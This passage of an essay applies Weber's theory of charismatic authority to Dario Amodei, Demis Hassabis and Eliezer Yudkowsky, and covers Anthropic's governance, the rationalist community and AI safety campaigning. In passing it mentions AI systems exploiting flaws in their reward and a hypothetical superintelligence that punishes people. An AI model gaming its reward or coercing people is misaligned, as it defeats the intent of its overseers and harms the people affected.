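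Outside the company, Amodei reaches people mainly through long essays, and his readers owe him no obedience. His 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, warns about trillion-dollar fortunes and the political influence they bring. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said had happened "almost by accident". He also saw "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the companies. Amodei attributes his position partly to luck, unlike Weber's charismatic leader, who claims a calling. Followers could still think him exceptional, and might like him better for acknowledging luck.

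In June 2026, The New Republic argued that Amodei and Altman describe their products as almost mystical so that they seem to be the only people who know how to regulate those products. It concluded that both are simply wealthy executives protecting their business. Amodei denies that his warnings are good marketing. Special knowledge would be a claim to charisma in Weber's sense, but such a claim needs recognition from others, and some of the officials Amodei deals with have attacked him instead. After he refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, an undersecretary of defense wrote that he "has a God-complex".

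That remark appears in d'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026). D'Ancona's own charge is moral. He writes of hubris presented as morality, and of "brilliant but feckless young people" whose shared presumption leads them to cult-like places. He accuses a group of believing too much in itself, rather than in one man.

### Anthropic's trust, listing and constitution

Anthropic also has arrangements that could outlast Amodei. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, have no financial stake in the company and have the power to choose directors, eventually a majority. The study of safety policies found that Anthropic was the only one of the twelve developers with a clear oversight body outside its board, but Anthropic scored only 25% for board oversight because it had no dedicated risk committee.

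Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which company law doesn't require, to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure. The trust makes office-holders responsible for that mission, so it looks like the closest thing Anthropic has to routinization. But Weber used the word for a change *from* charismatic authority, and the trust dates from the company's third year, so its rules may have developed alongside Amodei's personal standing instead of replacing it. The rules have also never been tested by a conflict like OpenAI's, in which directors tried to remove a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep.

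Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 brought the disclosure duties that ordinary corporate law imposes on any public company, regardless of what people think of its founder. Tesla's listing did not weaken Musk's influence over his admirers. The listing matters more for its effect on Anthropic's staff. D'Ancona reports that at the first trading price, the company's 5,300 employees were worth an average of $59 million each on paper, and about 600 of them, not counting the founders, had more than $100 million. Founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and employees have pledged 50%.

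Once these people can sell their shares, many of them will not need a salary. If they stay, that will be good evidence that something besides money keeps them there, though it could be the research or the mission as easily as Amodei.

Anthropic published the current version of its constitution in January 2026 and uses it to train Claude. It mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, with firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Despite its name, it doesn't limit Amodei or give the staff any rights, so it cannot be the routinization of his authority over them. At most it resembles the written doctrine that priests, in Weber's account of religion, make out of a prophet's teaching.

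Some writers have looked for authority in the chatbots themselves. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, argues that a chatbot that answers instantly, remembers earlier requests and adapts to each user's circumstances can become charismatic "one person at a time", without a leader addressing an audience. Most users take advice from chatbots, not orders, so in Weber's terms this is usually influence rather than authority. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) instead proposes adding a fourth type to Weber's three, "rational-technical authority", which rests on belief in the precision of computers.

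### Hassabis inside Alphabet

Demis Hassabis has the strongest scientific reputation of the three men and the least independence. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. He co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. As head of Google DeepMind, he reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

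A Nobel Prize is a form of recognition, but a committee awards it through a set procedure for expertise, and expertise is not enough for charismatic authority. Researchers who think Hassabis can do what other first-rate scientists cannot could point to AlphaFold as proof, or to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016.

Hassabis and DeepMind's other leaders spent years seeking greater legal independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without it. No staff revolt on the scale of OpenAI's followed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Alphabet's management put Hassabis in charge of both groups, including the Brain researchers, who had never chosen him.

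Hassabis's authority therefore looks mostly rational-legal, although Alphabet has never tried to dismiss him, and his staff might surprise it by backing him, as Altman's staff surprised OpenAI's board. The powers of those above him are also less clearly defined on safety than on ownership. Google DeepMind's safety policy refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it, but does not make clear whether they can overrule anyone or only advise.

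## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky has never run an AI company, and most of the people he has influenced never worked for him. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile from September 2025, he left school after eighth grade, taught himself computer science, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 to work on "friendly AI", meaning AI that would share human values. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Any authority he has over the wider AI safety movement can't come from owning shares or holding a formal position.

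Nobody seems to have published a study that applies Weber's theory to Yudkowsky by name. Journalists and critics often describe him in religious terms but don't use a theory of authority, so measuring their evidence against Weber's definitions goes beyond what they claim.

### His part in the field and the labs

Yudkowsky found his readers through blogs. According to The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic*, he and the economist Robin Hanson were the first writers of Overcoming Bias, which started in 2006 with links to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2009 he spun off LessWrong, a forum for "applied rationality". Asterisk's *Rat Traps* notes that within a few years LessWrong had other leading writers, such as Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better, which readers call the Sequences, drew the rationalist community together. In 2010 he began *Harry Potter and the Methods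 of Rationality*, fan fiction longer than *War and Peace*, to bring the same ideas to more people.

That year Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. In a February 2023 post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" (artificial general intelligence), helping DeepMind get funding, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". The compliment was barbed, because Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, which Yudkowsky wants people to stop building. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth.

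DT Next says that Yudkowsky "more or less invented" AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits him jointly with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It says the field got a technical programme only in 2016, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author was Dario Amodei. That paper turned broad concerns into five research problems, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its reward, or how to supervise it when its work is hard to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) traces the idea of alignment as a separate, preventive line of research to Bostrom, then to Amodei and others, and leaves Yudkowsky out. A researcher who entered the field through the 2016 paper could spend a whole career in it without reading the Sequences.

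### The prophet of doom

A New York Times profile called Yudkowsky "AI's prophet of doom", and Lawfare repeated the label when it discussed his book. The profile's stronger evidence of charismatic authority is that its writer routinely met employees of top AI companies who admitted, somewhat sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story had inspired their choice of career. According to DT Next, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew Yudkowsky in his early days, had the impression that Yudkowsky thought nobody else alive was clever enough to build AGI. Weber's charismatic leader claims this kind of exceptional gift, but Goertzel was describing Yudkowsky's opinion of himself, which doesn't show whether his followers shared it.

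Among the critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) come closest to a theory of Yudkowsky's position in the movement, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, and they say their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world. They wanted to answer those critics but could find no standard argument or single text that unites the AI safety community. They wrote that the community does have "a central figure: Eliezer Yudkowsky", so they answered his book.

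Barnett and colleagues consider the book's method closer to theology than to science. Yudkowsky and Soares theorise about immensely powerful beings that do not exist yet, use long chains of abstract reasoning, and explain their ideas through parables. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI. The ending allows only two outcomes, successful alignment or extinction. Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee today's language models, then said their theory had been compatible with them all along. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that a danger can be deduced from a future system's capabilities before any existing system shows it.

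A movement that had a central figure instead of a central argument would be close to Weber's charismatic type. But Barnett and colleagues show only that Yudkowsky is the person to argue with. They have an interest in making the movement look like one man's following, since a single book is easier to answer than a whole field. They do, however, say it would be unfair to dismiss him and Soares as religious leaders. Other hostile critics see no central figure. Gebru and Torres, whose argument *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises, trace the movement to seven overlapping ideologies, only one of which is rationalism, and connect them with eugenics.

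Yudkowsky's record also fits poorly with Weber's claim that charismatic leaders need success. In 2022 he announced that he and MIRI were adopting a strategy of "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. Some readers took this for an April Fools' joke, but Lawfare found his pessimism unchanged three years later. Weber would expect a leader whose mission was failing by his own account to lose his following, yet Yudkowsky went on to write a book for the general public and reach more people than before.

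As a prophet of doom, Yudkowsky may be an exception, because each advance in AI hurts his mission but makes his warning look better. Weber wrote about the Hebrew prophets of doom, whose standing rose after the disaster they had foretold. No one would be alive to see human extinction prove Yudkowsky right, so his readers have to judge him by his arguments and smaller predictions.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how much weight people should give to Yudkowsky's estimates. It drew so much discussion that its author followed up with long reflections, and conceded that the post should either have defended its overall claim about deference more explicitly or dropped it. The forum's community plainly defers to Yudkowsky to some extent, or the question would not have come up. But in Weber's theory followers have a duty to recognize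 the leader, whereas these readers were deciding how far to trust a forecaster.

### Where he gives orders

The best evidence on how Yudkowsky behaves as a leader comes from Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people linked to troubled groups on the edges of the community and also spoke to people who knew its early years. The interviewees included Brennan's former partners and clients, so Brennan was not a neutral observer, but they talked more openly than they would have to an outsider.

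Several of them thought that the Sequences contain the raw material for a cult, but Brennan found that Yudkowsky shows little interest in running one. He has had little to do with community-building projects, including the first rationalist group house and Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs LessWrong and a conference centre in Berkeley. He surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

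Yudkowsky and Soares demand that every AI company stop. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* notes that this includes Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI. None of the companies has complied. The employees who chose their careers because of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story work in the laboratories he wants shut. He also got Altman interested in AGI, and Altman went on to do what Yudkowsky now most opposes. (Yudkowsky had once set out to build AGI safely, so he may have regretted some of his influence only later.) In Weber's terms, he has influence without authority, because people took up his ideas but ignored his instructions.

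Yudkowsky's followers sometimes instruct him. Before the book came out, a fan suggested that he withdraw an erotic novel from Amazon to avoid putting off readers, and he did. He also replaced his golden top hat with a plain cap, "a result of observer feedback". Some followers still want a more polished spokesman.

The clearest case of Yudkowsky issuing a command comes from LessWrong in 2010. A member using the name Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had done real psychological harm to some readers, and he banned further comments on the subject. He could enforce the ban on the forum, as the founder of any website could, but not elsewhere, and his attempt to suppress "Roko's Basilisk" probably made it famous.

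An anthropologist who silently observed the forum interpreted the episode as apocalyptic despair. In this reading, a prophecy makes a prediction, but it also passes moral judgment on the present and calls people to act before it is too late. Forum members noticed the religious pattern too. Some compared the idea to Pascal's wager, and others said they had met it before in Sunday school. Critics suspected that the episode was meant to frighten people into donating to AI research. Silent observation can't establish whom the members would have obeyed, but an ordinary member, rather than the founder and supposed prophet, thought of the forum's most frightening idea, and it spread against the founder's orders.

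### His essays on cults

Yudkowsky had been worrying about devotion for years by then. He opened *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, published in December 2007, with a report that Wikipedia's top administrators had become obsessed with banning their critics. He warned readers not to conclude that only people with totalitarian tendencies would want to organise the world's knowledge. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, ordinary flaws in human reasoning pull any group towards cultishness, however good its central idea. Even a group devoted to rationality has to work against that pull.

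In *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, from March 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not look into other people's minds, so he did not know whether his long-time readers agreed with him because he made sense or because he had developed "creepy mind-control powers". The experience of Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, reassured him. According to a summary of the essay, critics made the same accusations against Graham, even likening the long hours of start-up founders to sleep deprivation in cults. Yudkowsky concluded that people who pride themselves on not conforming are simply quick to call things cults.

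The comparison is less reassuring than he thought, since both men might have had devoted followings. His question about his readers is still a good one, and Weber's prophets, who treated recognition as their due, did not ask it. But a leader can disclaim special authority and still have it in his followers' eyes. A warning against blind devotion might even make a teacher of rationality seem more trustworthy.

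### Readers who want a leader

Brennan's most important finding for Weber's theory is that some newcomers arrive hoping a trustworthy authority will remake their minds and then give them a part in saving the world. The Sequences seem to promise that an art of better thinking exists, and that anyone who learns it can join the small elite who will shape humanity's future. These newcomers find a community of ordinary people whose best techniques come from introductory statistics and cognitive behavioural therapy.

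Rationalists also learn to distrust official experts. Some discover that society is wrong about something, realise that they can't do better alone, and look for someone who can. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Weber noticed that a warlord's charisma depends on the demand for it. Yudkowsky's writing seems to have created a demand for a leader, a role that he did not want and that other people filled.

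Investigators have linked one splinter group, the Zizians, to six violent deaths, and members of others described abuse and lasting trauma. Of these groups, only Black Lotus, which organised a camp at the Burning Man festival, clearly fits the charismatic pattern. Its leader, Brent Dill, persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that looking after him was therefore the most useful thing they could do. Weber argued that charismatic leaders must prove themselves, and this claim let Dill postpone doing so. Former members of Leverage Research, by contrast, insisted that no single person was to blame.

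Brennan's interviewees mostly blamed beliefs for what went wrong, and thought isolation and manipulation had made it worse. If they are right, a theory of leaders can explain only part of what happened. Ten interviews can't show how common such groups are. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting.

### From a founding text to a career

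The movement now has much of what Weber expected from routinization. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) reported that people meet at Lightcone's conference centre every Tuesday evening to read and discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". The centre also hosts a conference each spring for rationalist bloggers and their readers. The Center for Applied Rationality runs workshops on how to think, whereas Weber held that true charisma can never be taught. It tests new techniques on outside volunteers and drops those that don't seem to help.

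Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues (2024) studied how AI safety recruits people and produces its knowledge. They call the field an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. According to an abstract from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), they examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members have since spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. None of this needs a leader, and career advice is an ordinary way to recruit followers.

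Personal standing probably still matters a lot, however. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small and had only one reader, but without independent checks, people have to rely on reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have left behind some of academia's strengths as well as its weaknesses. A field like that gives well-known people considerable influence, but it can spread that influence among many of them.

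The AI safety movement was first funded by gifts, which Weber thought typical of charismatic movements. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded AI safety through his foundation's Future Fund. His exchange went bankrupt that same year and the fund dissolved, but the movement survived. Brennan describes a more settled arrangement through the example of Mike Blume, who once lived in the first rationalist group house and got out of bed because he believed the future of the universe depended on it. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan calls a common path. In Weber's terms, he has joined the laity, who support the cause from an ordinary income.

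People who want to make a living from the cause have a harder time. Many lack the skills for a job in AI research or policy, and Brennan describes them drifting "from small grant to small grant" and between badly run non-profits. Weber expected staff to set conditions for joining once they had livelihoods to protect. AI safety seems to have far more believers than jobs, and Brennan wants the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting one.

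It is less clear that any of this routinized Yudkowsky's charisma. Other people built most of the institutions, and many of the ideas came from Bostrom, from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources) and from researchers inside the AI companies. The weekly readings suggest that the Sequences still hold the rationalists together. This is compatible with Barnett and colleagues' claim that no text unites AI safety, because AI safety is a different, larger group and the Sequences, which are essays on reasoning, are not its textbook.

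In 2023 Yudkowsky moved to Washington state, far from the Bay Area, which provided a rough test of what would happen if he left. Two years later the Tuesday readings and the spring conference were still going on in Berkeley, and nobody had needed to look for a successor. The test is mild because he was still alive and still speaking out, but a following that depended on his presence should have shown some strain.

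### Other leaders

The 2025 book was part of a turn towards campaigning among the general public. Yudkowsky was used to readers who would read thousands of pages of jargon, and he needed help to write for anyone else. Soares joked that Yudkowsky had written 300% of the book and that he had written "another negative 200%". They wanted an international treaty to shut down AI development.

The largest appeal of 2026 came from inside the AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some of them may well have grown up reading Yudkowsky, but they asked for less than he does. Pacing would let the work continue, and he thinks it should end.

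Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His standing comes from academic research, not from the rationalists. His appeal is closer to a command than most of what Yudkowsky tells his fans. Even if many employees resigned, their resignations would be hard to interpret, because some might have left on Bengio's word and others because he had convinced them.

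Weber expected two charismatic leaders with competing claims to fight until one of them turned out to have been wrong from the start. The safety movement, by contrast, has so far accommodated people who want to slow the companies from within, people who want to quit, and Yudkowsky, who wants to shut the companies down, and an employee who agrees with none of them can still attend the Tuesday reading.
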